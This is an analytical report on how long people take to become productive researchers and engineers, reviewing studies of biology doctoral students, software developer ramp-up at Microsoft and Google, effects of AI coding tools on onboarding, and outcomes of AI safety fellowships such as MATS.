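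The 4.2 figure is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that students were 4.2 times as likely to improve, although the paper puts it that way. If 25% of students without talkative postdocs in their laboratories improved steadily, the figure would imply that about 58% of students with them did, with a margin of error from 35% to 79%. Laboratories with talkative postdocs may also attract better students or have more money. Perhaps nearly all advisers take part in discussions, which would leave few laboratories without an active adviser for comparison.

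People plausibly learn a lot from colleagues a few years ahead of them, who are there when something goes wrong. In interviews, students most often said that postdocs gave them hands-on instruction. Counting only the adviser's hours as supervision would therefore miss much of the help students get, and would make some of them look more independent than they are.

### Whether skills arrive in steps

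Flat scores might also mean that students spend a long time stuck and then improve quickly. Education researchers use the term *threshold concept* for an idea that is hard to grasp, changes how a person sees the whole subject, and makes further learning possible. A student who hasn't yet grasped such an idea may work hard for months with little visible progress.

Feldon, Rates and Sun (2017), in *Doctoral conceptual thresholds in cellular and molecular biology*, identified two candidate thresholds from interviews with doctoral students and recent graduates, which were designing controls and reading the literature critically without dismissing everything in it. Students tend to begin by believing whatever is in print, then find fault with every paper, and only later learn to weigh strengths against weaknesses.

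Kang and colleagues looked for thresholds in the scores from the four-year study. They built a model that predicted a student's score on one skill from the same student's earlier scores, then checked whether adding a second skill improved the prediction. It helped only in predicting scores on controls and replication, where nine of the twelve other skills improved the prediction. In 100,000 simulated runs, chance never produced such a concentration of results on one skill.

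The effect is tiny, though. The correlation between predicted and actual scores for controls was 0.014 without the extra skill and at most 0.084 with it, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. An adviser couldn't use predictions that weak to judge whether a particular student is ready to learn about controls. Crossing a threshold should also help students learn other skills, but earlier scores on controls didn't significantly improve the prediction of any other skill. The results fit the idea that students learn about controls late, after several other skills, much better than the idea of a sudden step.

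### Short courses and longer placements

If research skill came mainly from instruction, an intensive course might help students develop it faster. Many US doctoral programmes run "boot camps" of two days to two weeks, or summer courses of up to eight weeks, to teach new students subjects such as statistics and experimental design. Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017) tested whether these courses worked in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, using the first two years of data from the same biology students. Of the 294 students, 48 had attended such a course.

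The researchers made 115 comparisons between students who had attended and those who hadn't, covering skill scores, publications, confidence and sense of belonging. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant differences. The few differences that were significant before the correction all favoured the students who hadn't attended.

Students weren't randomly assigned to the courses, so weaker students might have been more likely to attend. The researchers adjusted for earlier research experience and some personal characteristics, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With only 48 attenders, the study would also often fail to detect a benefit smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and a two-week course is unlikely to produce a larger one. Even so, a large and lasting benefit looks unlikely. Earlier praise for boot camps came mostly from participants'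 own reports, and people tend to overestimate how much they learn from short, intense teaching.

A full semester of teaching does a little better. *Self-Efficacy and Performance of Research Skills among First-Semester Bioscience Doctoral Students* describes a course at a private US university that included explicit training in experimental design. At the start and end of the course, its evaluators gave 45 students a 14-question multiple-choice test written for undergraduates. The average score rose from 63.8% to 68.9%, a gain of less than one correct answer. About a fifth of the students did worse the second time.

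All of these students had already worked in a laboratory, many for three years or more, but the length of that experience explained only about 2% of the variation in their starting scores. Timmerman and colleagues had also found no significant difference in experimental design between students with more and less research experience. People can evidently spend years running experiments without learning much about designing them, perhaps because someone else usually designs them.

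Undergraduate programmes offer a more direct comparison of training times. In *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program*, Vu, Arruda and colleagues (2026) followed 117 students at California State University, Long Beach, of whom 53 spent two years in a research programme and 64 spent one year in an accelerated version. Both versions provided paid research with a faculty mentor, classes and career support.

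At the end, the two-year students rated their own research skills 0.28 points higher on a six-point scale than the one-year students did. More of them had published (26.1% against 9.7%), and they had given more talks at professional conferences. The two groups had similar grades, won similar numbers of awards and went on to graduate school at similar rates. About 36% of the one-year students entered doctoral programmes, compared with 26% of the two-year students, but in groups this small that difference could easily be due to chance.

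The second year may simply have given students time to finish a paper. The effect of the programme's length is also hard to separate from differences between the students who chose each version, because the shorter one was for people in their last year of college and selected them partly for having done research already. Vu and colleagues do show that one year can be enough to prepare such students for graduate school. But they didn't test whether the students could do better research, and students' opinions of their own skill are a poor substitute for such a test.

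### What the writing leaves out

Much of what a researcher learns never appears in a proposal. Feldon and colleagues point out that they didn't measure bench skills, the practical skills needed to run an experiment. A biologist who has learned to keep delicate cells alive, or a computer scientist who can now find a bug in a day instead of a month, might write much the same proposal as before, so their scores could stay flat while these skills improve quickly. The one-year study included some computer scientists among its 24 engineers but didn't report their results separately, so there is little basis for applying any of the scores to machine learning.

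The students had to write their proposals without co-authors or editors, but they could still describe an experiment that their adviser had designed. This may be why experimental design already scored 1.92 in the first year and hardly rose afterwards. A first-year student who writes up the laboratory's standard design can get the same mark as a fourth-year student who works one out independently. The rubric then wouldn't show that the fourth-year student no longer needs someone else to design the experiment, which is the change that matters most for becoming a competent researcher.

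Advisers are better placed to see this change, but their judgements don't match the blind scores. *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development* (Feldon, Maher and colleagues, 2014) compared students' and mentors' views of the students' abilities with raters' scores of the students' proposals. Students and mentors usually picked out different strengths and weaknesses. When they commented on the same skill, they disagreed about how good the student was in 44% of cases in the autumn and 75% in the spring. For most skills, neither the student's view nor the mentor's agreed with the blind scores more often than chance would predict.

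Some mentors are presumably poor judges, especially if they are busy and see only finished results. But mentors can also see how a student reacts when an experiment fails, which the raters can't learn from a single document. If the mentors are mostly right, the blind scores measure something rather narrow, but if they are mostly wrong, universities are relying on bad judgements to decide who is ready for a degree. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would need a third measure, such as how the students' next projects turned out when they ran them alone.

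Some of the findings remain fairly credible despite these objections. Students differ a lot when they arrive, and those who start ahead tend to stay ahead. New graduate students improve measurably within a year at using the literature and framing a question, while skill with data develops later or over a longer period. It is much less certain that half the biology students failed to improve, since their flat scores could reflect a change of document or an improvement that the rubric can't detect.

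The tests also stop too early to show when people become competent. The biology students in the four-year study were last tested in their fourth year, before most of them would have finished their doctorates, and none of these studies retested participants as postdocs or in their first independent post.

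## Workplace records: how long software developers take to become productive

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of how newcomers progress. Their version control systems store every change that developers submit to the shared code, with its author and date. Researchers can therefore see what somebody produced in their third week or their third year, without waiting for a degree or a grant. Much of the daily work in AI research is also programming, so these records give some idea of how quickly a new member of a research team might become useful.

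New developers generally contribute something within weeks and match their colleagues' volume of work within a few months to a year. They keep improving at difficult work for years.

### Counting tasks and allowing for their difficulty

Zhou and Mockus (2010), in *Developer fluency*, studied how developers' work changed over their first three years on a project. They first counted the tasks each person completed per month. On three small and medium projects, the count rose for a few months and then levelled off. On a large project, it took up to twelve months to level off. But when they adjusted for task difficulty, productivity was still rising after three years.

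Suppose a developer fixes eight bugs a month by the end of her first six months, most of them misspelt labels and broken links. Two years later she still fixes eight a month, but these bugs appear only when several parts of the system interact, and each would take an average colleague three times as long to fix as one of her early ones. Her simple count hasn't improved since the first six months, but her output adjusted for difficulty has tripled. A manager can use the count to judge when she will stop slowing the team down, but needs the adjusted measure to judge when she will be able to handle whatever comes up. Three years of data weren't enough to show when the adjusted measure levels off.

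Zhou and Mockus also found that people's tasks became steadily more important to customers, the system as a whole, the team and the project's future over the three years. Since managers and senior colleagues usually decide who gets such work, this trend partly reflects growing trust, which may come later than the ability to do the work. Some of the increase could also come from weaker developers leaving early.

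### New hires at Microsoft

In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2015) studied new hires in eight Microsoft product groups, including Windows, Office and Azure, using check-in records from mid-2009 to early 2014. A check-in is a change that a developer submits to the main version of the code. New hires counted as ramped up once their output reached the median for existing employees in the same group. The researchers measured output in check-ins, lines of code changed and files changed.

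Microsoft's figures are confidential, so the researchers published ramp-up times only as proportions. The second column below gives each group's typical ramp-up time as a share of the longest, which was the time new hires in the slowest group took to catch up in number of files changed.

| Measure of output | Ramp-up time in the eight groups | Mid-level hires compared with entry-level | Senior hires compared with entry-level |
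|---|---|---|---|
| Number of check-ins | 32–45% of the longest | Within about 5% | Within about 5% |
| Lines changed | 45–81% | 13% slower | 6% slower |
| Files changed | 68–100% | 22% slower | 22% slower |

If the slowest group took ten months to catch up on files (a hypothetical figure), new hires in all eight groups would have caught up on check-ins after about three to four and a half months. The order doesn't depend on that figure. People first learn to submit changes as often as their colleagues, then to make changes as large, and last to make changes that affect as many files, which requires knowing how the parts of a system fit together. In the summary of a follow-up paper, also titled *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi and colleagues (2017) wrote that new hires "often take several weeks" to match existing employees, but didn't say there which measure they meant.

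Experienced people were no faster. Entry-level hires had no industry experience, mid-level hires had one to three years of it or a higher qualification such as a doctorate, and senior hires had more than three years. The entry-level group made its first check-in soonest, and the median time for the other two groups was about 20% longer. Senior hires are likely to get harder assignments and to spend more time on design and meetings, and none of the three measures accounts for either. The results therefore probably don't mean that experience makes people worse at learning a codebase.

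The target is the existing employees' median, and half of them are below it at any given time, so an adequate developer might never count as ramped up. The existing employees also included people who had just transferred from other parts of Microsoft and were still learning the code, which would make the median easier to reach.

Rastogi and colleagues also surveyed new hires and got complete answers from 411 of the 1,189 they contacted, all of whom had been at Microsoft for 6 to 13 months. Poor documentation was the most common complaint about getting to a first check-in, and people also lost time getting permissions and setting up their machines. Mentors, familiar tools and a willingness to ask questions helped them catch up. Respondents said that colleagues who had recently ramped up themselves helped most, similar to what biology doctoral students said about postdocs.

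Their opinions should be treated with some caution. Seventy-five people answered that a lack of documentation *reduces* the time to a first check-in, which is so implausible that many of them must have misread the scale. New hires praised boot camps in their written comments, but in the multiple-choice section they said that preparatory tasks and training programmes made ramp-up longer.

### Whether a quick start predicts anything

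The 2015 study found little sign that newcomers who contribute early also catch up early. The correlation between the time to a first check-in and the further time needed to catch up ranged from −0.52 to +0.13, depending on the group and the measure, and was usually weak. Most of the correlations were negative, so people who started late tended to need slightly less time afterwards. This could happen simply because of how the researchers split the period. If two people both catch up after six months, the one who first checked in code after two months has four months left, and the one who took three months has only three.

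More recent work at Microsoft suggests that an early start is useful. Most developers now submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it into the shared code. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation of about 4,000 developers that gave new hires a trivial first task, such as fixing a typo. Compared with a control group, these new hires reached their first pull request 30% sooner and submitted 23% more pull requests over their first twelve months. In interviews, they said the exercise was useful because they set up their machines and learned how the team worked.

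This is better evidence than a correlation, because the organisation deliberately changed how people started. But Houck and colleagues don't explain how the organisation chose the control group. Also, 23% more pull requests needn't mean 23% more work, because people who begin with tiny changes may get into the habit of submitting smaller pull requests.

Houck and colleagues also write that by a new hire's tenth pull request, they have a "greater than 50% chance" of predicting the person's coding output over the next two years. This figure is hard to judge without knowing what counts as a correct prediction. Random guessing would be right half the time if the choice were between above-average and below-average output, but 50% would be remarkable if the choice were among ten levels of output.

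### Google's check on the measures

At Google, Green, Jaspan and colleagues (2023) tested whether measures like these match developers' own sense of being up to speed. *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 5* compares logs of engineers' work with a survey of more than 3,000 developers, who rated how far they had ramped up on 17 key engineering tasks. *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, a summary by DX, which sells productivity measurement, reports that two of the three candidate measures were reasonable stand-ins for ramp-up. These were the time spent actively coding per line of code and the number of lines submitted, both normalised. The longer people had been at Google, the faster they coded, the more they submitted and the more ramped up they felt.

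The researchers warned that both measures are "highly erratic and noisy on an individual level" and are only good for comparing groups. If the estimate for one person is typically wrong by ten weeks in either direction, it is useless for deciding whether that person is ready for harder work. The average for 400 such people will typically be wrong by only half a week, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Averaging wouldn't remove an error that affects everyone in the same direction, such as one caused by a new tool that makes all code longer.

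Google used the measures to study the start of the pandemic, when it began onboarding people remotely, and found that new engineers took three to six weeks longer to ramp up. Remote onboarding is a plausible cause, since newcomers could no longer ask the person at the next desk for help. But mentors were also adjusting to working from home, often with children around, so the same delay might not occur at a company that had been remote for years.

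None of the Microsoft or Google measures subtracts the hours that mentors and reviewers spend on a newcomer's work, so a newcomer can count as productive before the team gains anything overall.

### Learning a codebase and learning the profession

Even experienced developers have to learn a new codebase when they change jobs. Those interviewed for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) generally thought they had taken two to six months to settle into their team. One experienced developer felt confident after a month and in full control after two. People with little or no work experience said they needed at least a month more. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021) notes that the process can last more than six months even for people who move within a company, who already know the profession and many of the company's habits.

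Developers therefore seem to spend most of the ramp-up period learning one codebase and team. This also affects comparisons of AI systems with people, because a contractor new to the code will be slower than its maintainer even if both are equally skilled.

Beginners can settle in with only an extra month or so, before they have learned the profession, because they only need to do the work their team expects of them. Teams expect much less of a beginner. To see what beginners lack, Begel and Simon (2008), in *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, watched eight recent graduates at Microsoft for a total of 85 hours during their first six months. The graduates could program, write design specifications and keep going when a problem was hard. They got stuck on communication, collaboration and finding their way around, as well as on technical matters.

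Their jobs also differed from their coursework. *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), notes on a talk by Begel, reports that they read far more code than they wrote, and spent more time reproducing, reporting and sorting bugs than fixing them. In a companion paper, *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again* (2008), Begel and Simon attribute much of the graduates' behaviour to their being newcomers trying to fit into an organisation. In their chapter in Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (2010), they trace many of the problems to poor communication skills and social naïveté, and recommend intensive mentoring in the first month.

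A graduate might spend two days on an error that a colleague could have explained in five minutes. The missing information is specific to that codebase, but knowing when to stop and ask is a skill the graduate can take to the next job. Begel and Simon observed only eight people, all at one company, so they can't show how common each problem is or how long people take to get over it. But their observations make it doubtful that more programming practice alone would have solved the graduates' problems.

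Promotions give a rough idea of how long it takes to learn the profession. Chip Huyen's *Analysis of compensation, level, and experience details of 19k tech workers* (2020) found that graduates take about a year on average to leave the entry level. People spend about four years as a software engineer before becoming a senior engineer, and another four before becoming a staff engineer, the next main grade. Reaching distinguished engineer, a grade near the top, takes 18 years on average.

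Many technology companies expect senior engineers to take a loosely defined project and complete it with little help, so they are probably the closest equivalent to competent researchers. The comparison is inexact because a product manager may have chosen the project. Four or five years from graduation to senior engineer is slightly less than the 5.7 years a typical US doctorate takes, but companies and universities set different standards, so the similar numbers don't mean the two skills take equally long to learn.

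Differences in average experience between grades can also be a misleading measure of how long promotion takes. At Google, Huyen found that people at level 7 had a year less experience on average than people at level 6. Huyen suggests that only very good engineers reach level 7, and that they rise quickly, while level 6 also includes many people who will stay there. The same effect could distort the figures for lower grades. The figures also predate the widespread use of AI coding tools, and companies' promotion rules and budgets affect them just as funding affects the dates of academic posts.

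### Whether AI tools shorten ramp-up

The best-known figures on AI and ramp-up come from the company DX. Its *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* reported on new hires at six multinationals in 2025. Those who used AI coding tools every day took 49 days to reach their tenth merged pull request, compared with 91 days for those who didn't use AI. Weekly users took 73.5 days and monthly users 84. In April 2026, DX's *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* gave an average of 33 days for daily users across 400 companies, down from 39 in the last quarter of 2025.

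DX sells measurement tools to the kind of company it studies, so it has a commercial interest in these numbers getting attention. However, in a 2026 discussion in DX's *Engineering Enablement*, its chief executive, Abi Noda, presented less exciting data, in which most organisations' pull requests had risen by only 10 to 15%.

The gap between 49 and 91 days may have a lot to do with which developers use AI daily. Developers who write code all day have more reason to use a coding assistant, and they will submit more pull requests with or without one. In *AI-assisted engineering*, a report by DX's technology chief Laura Tacho, only 1.5% of developers were known non-users in late 2025. These developers may work on old systems where AI tools help little and every change is slow. Tacho describes the link between AI use and faster onboarding as a correlation.

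DX's figures also show, surprisingly, that neither group got faster after onboarding. The group that took 49 days to submit ten pull requests averaged 1.4 a week over that time and 1.3 a week afterward. The group that took 91 days averaged 0.8 a week, then 0.65. The time to a tenth pull request therefore seems to measure how often people submit code in general, and is a poor measure of how quickly they learn a new codebase.

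Another possible explanation for the fall to 33 days is that the average leaves out recent hires who haven't yet submitted ten pull requests. If two developers start on the same day and one takes 20 days to reach ten while the other takes 90, the average is 20 days when measured after a month and 55 when measured after three. The newest hires will therefore look faster than earlier ones even if nothing has changed. Tacho warns that the figures in her report will change as more people reach the milestone. DX's comparison of the share of people who still hadn't reached ten pull requests after three months avoids this problem. That share was half of the non-users and less than a fifth of the daily users, so the difference between the groups is real, whatever its cause.

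DX acknowledges that the measure doesn't show the quality of the changes, how much rework they cause or how well new hires understand the system. Tacho found that some companies had fewer failed changes as AI use increased and others had many more. AI may have weakened the reason for counting early pull requests. Making a trivial first change helped Microsoft's new hires because they had to set up their machines and learn the team's customs to do it. If an AI agent does all that, a new hire can submit ten changes without learning much about the code.

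However, some of what delays newcomers isn't worth learning, and automating it clearly helps. Houck and colleagues report that FirstMate, an AI onboarding tool, sets up machines, finds documents and explains the layout of the code, which cut the time to a first pull request by 65%. Microsoft's new hires had complained about much the same obstacles a decade earlier.

Experiments show more clearly how AI affects learning. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers who used AI assistants finished a programming task in 30.7% less time at the median, and many found that AI made it easier to start on unfamiliar technology. This is evidence that AI speeds up a first contribution. Shen and Tamkin tested what people had learned in a 2026 trial, described in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). They randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn with or without AI, then tested everyone without it. The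 AI group scored 17% lower on the test and did not finish the learning task significantly faster.

Other trials show that this loss isn't inevitable. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares Shen and Tamkin's result with a trial by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised the later unaided scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained a week later. In both trials, people who used AI to understand the material did better than those who had it do the work for them. But the participants chose how to use it, and stronger learners may be more inclined to ask for explanations. The trials are also much shorter than a real ramp-up period, and coding agents have since improved so much that both the time savings and the temptation to hand over the whole task would probably be greater now.

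Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) described a similar trade-off, in that they thought learning with AI was faster but shallower. In 12 of the 13 interviews, developers said they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because AI could tell them. They still asked about the project's conventions, the rules of the business and how to structure the system. AI now seems to answer many of the general questions, whose answers juniors would once have learned as part of the profession, while people still answer those that depend on the project.

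## Short research fellowships in AI and what their graduates go on to do

Research fellowships in AI last a few months, and many people who complete one publish something or find a research job within a year. Their progress looks far quicker than in an academic career, partly because fellows arrive with a lot of training, have passed a demanding selection process and work with a mentor who often supplies the research question.

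The fullest data come from MATS, a non-profit programme that has trained people in AI safety research since late 2021. Much of this research is about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

### How the fellowships work

A MATS fellow works full-time for 10 or 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Over 12 weeks, that minimum is 12 hours with the mentor out of 480 hours of work. A research manager also meets most fellows every week to help them plan and get unstuck.

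Each mentor or small group of mentors leads a "stream" built around a research agenda, and applicants choose which streams to apply to. Fellows have their own projects, but in an area the mentor has already judged worth studying.

Ten weeks is rarely enough to finish a paper. Fellows who stayed for a four-month extension in 2024 told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum during the main programme. Mentors were less involved in the extension and expected more independence. The extension now lasts 6 or 12 months, and MATS reports that about three quarters of fellows continue into it. The typical fellow's total support is therefore closer to a year than to three months.

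Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started a similar programme in 2025. It planned a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, mainly mid-career professionals moving into safety research, and wanted each to be first or joint first author of a paper. The programme now lasts four months. Anthropic says its researchers pitch project ideas, and that fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor.

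Some companies have also run residencies, which employ people from other fields for a fixed period. Google's began in 2016 as a one-year programme, and OpenAI's lasts six months. These residencies are partly long job trials. Neither company has published outcome data as detailed as MATS's.

### Who gets in

Neither MATS nor Anthropic requires a PhD, but most fellows have had years of relevant education. Of the 63 people MATS admitted in winter 2023–24, 28% had or were working on a PhD, 30% a master's degree, and 38% a bachelor's degree. MATS had told applicants that its ideal candidate had done technical research at postgraduate level, although engineering experience was enough for some mentors.

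Many also already worked on the subject. When asked what they would have done that winter without MATS, 24% said they would have done alignment research without a mentor and 13% with one.

Places have become much harder to get. MATS admitted 15% of applicants in winter 2023–24. For summer 2026, it made offers to 5.7% of applicants (126 of 2,203), according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

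### What fellows do afterwards

The programmes collect nearly all the outcome data themselves. MATS followed up the 2024 extension fellows, surveyed its alumni in 2024 and 2025, and publishes overall totals on its web page *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

| Source | People covered | Working in AI safety | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 alumni, 46% of those from the first four programmes | 78% | 68% |
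| MATS, 2024 extension | 18 of 36 fellows, about five months afterwards | 61% full-time, 22% partly | About 75% of all fellows |
| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 alumni, response rate not given | Figures inconsistent | 64% of the 106 with a known cohort |
| MATS, 2026 website | 631 participants, method not given | 75% of alumni | More than 220 papers in total |
| Anthropic, 2026 | More than 200 fellows | Over 35% joined Anthropic's safety work | Over 65% |

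The 2024 survey's results could be far off because more than half the alumni didn't answer. The 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni. The share of all alumni doing alignment work would be 36% if none of those who didn't answer were doing it, and 90% if all of them were. People who have left a field probably have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share is likely to be below the 78% found among respondents.

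That 78% also combines two different groups. Forty-nine per cent of respondents were working or interning on alignment, and 29% were doing alignment research "independently", which here means only that they had no employer. One alumnus called that life "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

The standard for publishing was fairly low. The most common publication in the 2024 survey was a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Posts there don't need peer review.

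The 2025 survey is harder to use. MATS warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni. The employment figures are also inconsistent, as the table puts between 83% and 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the accompanying text gives 50 to 80% or more. The publication figures look more plausible. About a third of the 106 respondents reported a paper at a leading conference.

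MATS used to advertise that 80% of alumni worked in the field, counting only people who had finished before 2025. The newer figure of 75% may include recent fellows who are still looking for work, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that results have got worse.

MATS also keeps its own record of fellows' publications, which doesn't depend on who answers a survey. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the totals as of May 2026. Of the 96 people it lists from the summer 2025 programme and its extension, 57 (59%) had published less than a year after starting. Of the 75 from summer 2024, 57 (76%) had published after about two years.

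Anthropic's figures are less detailed. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, reports that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and that 25% to 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received full-time offers. The overall publication rate is lower, at 65%, which may be because recent fellows haven't finished their papers.

### What mentors think of them

Mentors assessed 56 of the 63 fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort. They thought 77% of them could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new AI safety research organisation.

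Of these outcomes, founding an organisation is the closest to independence, because the founder has to choose a direction for other people to follow. It also takes money and an interest in management, so a competent researcher could easily fall outside the 16% who founded one. A first-author paper is weaker evidence of independence, because a fellow can write one on a question the mentor chose, as doctoral students often do.

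Mentors of later cohorts scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission. The average was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts. Reviewers rated "research independence" in applications for two of these cohorts, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, but mentors didn't rate it afterwards, so the ratings don't show whether it grew.

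Adding a question about independence might not help much, because the score could easily become another measure of the mentor's general impression. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in the four scores. A mentor who is impressed by someone's research also tends to give them high marks for commitment.

Mentors may also see fewer of a fellow's difficulties than a supervisor would in an ordinary job. MATS noted in an early retrospective that mentors help decide which fellows progress, which gives fellows a reason to avoid asking them for help. A fellow who takes every problem to a friend instead could look more independent to the mentor than they are.

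Other measures of quality are inconclusive. Reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these grades correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.06 to 0.23) and hardly at all with later publication. Blind scores and mentors' opinions of doctoral students also disagreed. The plan may test a different skill from the one mentors see, or either the grades or the mentors' ratings may be mostly noise.

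### Why fellows move so much faster than academics

Some of the gap comes from comparing different milestones. A biologist who wins a first major grant at 41 already runs a laboratory. A fellow who publishes after nine months has done what many doctoral students do early in their training, with an adviser's help. A job at an AI company is a better sign of ability, but a new hire may still work on questions someone else sets.

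Earlier training accounts for more of fellows' success in publishing, since a third-year doctoral student who publishes nine months into a fellowship has had nearly four years of research training. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that an applicant's publication record was the strongest single predictor of later publishing in the two most recent cohorts it studied. The evidence is thin, since only 23 of the 108 fellows analyzed had published by then. A good record could also reflect either training or talent, so the finding doesn't show how much is due to earlier education and how much to choosing able people.

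Selection is clearly strong, but its effects are hard to measure using data only on the people admitted. MATS found that a standard programming test predicted who would be admitted but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. Programming skill may still matter in research. Applicants with poor test scores probably get in only by being unusually good at something else, which can hide the benefit of programming skill among those admitted.

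Information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. Low figures are to be expected even if ability on arrival matters a great deal, because applicants who reach the final group resemble each other more than applicants in the whole pool do, and mentors' ratings are imprecise. The figures could also mean that performance depends mostly on the project, the mentor and what fellows learn.

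Experiments on AI models are also fast and fairly cheap. A fellow can often run one on a small model overnight, see that it failed and try again the next day, while a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells or animals to grow. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, which pays for a lot of small experiments. But in the United States, a doctorate in computer science takes about as long as one in other fields. Quick experiments help people finish a first paper sooner, but they don't seem to have shortened the doctorate.

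AI safety is a young field, which probably helps newcomers. MATS estimated in its winter 2023–24 retrospective that the field had only about 500 technical researchers. Newcomers have less earlier work to master, and employers can't require ten years' experience because the field barely existed ten years ago. But a small field also has few jobs. Most of the 2024 extension fellows wanted to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Three of the 18 people it followed up had no work five months later. Anthropic's fellows have been more successful, perhaps because Anthropic can watch them work for months before deciding whether to hire them.

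Finally, mentors save fellows a lot of time by steering them towards a good question. This help takes time from the mentors' own research, and 95% of MATS mentors said that taking on one more fellow would have slowed their own projects. None of the publication figures account for that lost time.

The existing data can't show how much each of these causes contributes. Nearly every fellow works in a young field, runs fast experiments and has a mentor, so comparing fellows with each other reveals little about any of the three. Even the benefit of extra time is uncertain. Among the summer 2024 fellows, 31 of the 33 who did the extension have published, compared with 26 of the 42 who didn't, but fellows needed a strong project and their mentor's endorsement to continue. Comparing fellows who brought their own research question with those who took one from a mentor would be more informative, but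 it would require recording who thought of each question.

### Whether fellowships create skill or find it

Alumni generally think MATS helped. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without it. In 2025, the benefit they named most often was greater research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger CV had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The last three would help someone get a job even without any gain in skill.

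A better test would compare applicants just above the admission line with those just below it. These applicants should be very similar, so if the admitted ones later did much better, the fellowship would be the likely reason. MATS had a natural comparison group in summer 2026, when it put 63 people on a waiting list. Researchers would have to compare applicants within each stream, because mentors rank their own applicants and there is no single admission line. They should also group people by whether they initially received an offer, because some on the waiting list may later get a place or join another fellowship.

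Comparing 63 people in each group would be enough to detect a large effect, such as a rise in the publication rate from 40% to 65%, but could easily miss a rise of ten percentage points. Including several years of applicants would give a clearer answer. Admitting borderline applicants by lottery would be better still because it would remove any remaining difference between the two groups.

Publications and jobs would still be poor measures of skill, because the fellowship itself provides a mentor, a project and a line on a CV. To measure what people had learned, the programme would need to give admitted and rejected applicants the same unfamiliar research problem before the fellowship and another a year later. Applicants would work on both without a mentor, and raters would mark the work without knowing who had been admitted. Even a few days' work on an open question would test whether people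 could choose a sensible experiment and notice when it had gone wrong.

Nobody appears to have published such a study of an AI fellowship. MATS (2026) ran 31 analyses of its selection process, eight of them comparing cohorts, but none followed up the applicants it rejected. In a discussion titled *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, one participant suggested tracking the graduates of several programmes over time, including SPAR, a part-time remote programme that takes about three times as many people. This comparison would have the same problem as the existing data, because the programmes admit different people. The null results for biology boot camps are a reason not to assume that short, intensive training works, although those courses were shorter and didn't give students a mentor and a year to finish a project.

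## Supervisors' and researchers' accounts of what a useful junior still lacks

Mentors on research fellowships usually supply the question, and often give a lot of other help that the finished paper doesn't mention. Interviews with supervisors and students are the best source on what this help involves. Supervisors mostly describe juniors who are clever, hard-working and able to do what they're asked, but who get stuck when nobody tells them the next step. Many can't yet tell a good question from a poor one.

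### One project, step by step

Suppose an AI laboratory wants to make its language model cheaper to run on long documents. The standard model compares each word with every earlier word, which takes more computation as the text grows. Comparing each word only with the 500 before it takes less, and the laboratory wants to know how much accuracy the model would lose. Ben, an intern, spends seven weeks on the problem under Ruth, a senior researcher. Both people and all the results are invented.

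| Step | What Ben does | What Ruth supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Reads the papers Ruth sends him | Has already dropped four other ideas, one because another group had nearly finished it |
| Designing the study | Lists the settings to compare | Picks a model small enough to train overnight and decides how large a loss would matter |
| Building | Writes and debugs the cheaper version | Tells him which code to start from and warns him that it cuts off long documents by default |
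| Running | Starts twelve training runs and restarts two that crash | Gets him the computing time |
| Analysing | Finds that the cheaper version scores six points lower | Asks how it does on documents of under 500 words |
| Responding to the result | Finds a bug, fixes it and repeats the runs | Tells him to do this before trying anything new |
| Stopping | Wants to test more settings | Decides that the remaining loss of one point is too small to matter, and ends the project |
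| Writing up | Makes the graphs and drafts the text | Removes a claim about larger models that the results don't support |

Ruth's question about short documents takes her a few seconds. On texts of under 500 words, the two versions make the same comparisons, so they should score about the same. Ben finds that the cheaper version is six points worse there too, so the loss must come from a mistake in his code. If Ruth hadn't asked, the laboratory would have rejected a good method. Senior researchers often write bugs like Ben's, but they are more likely to suspect one when a result looks odd.

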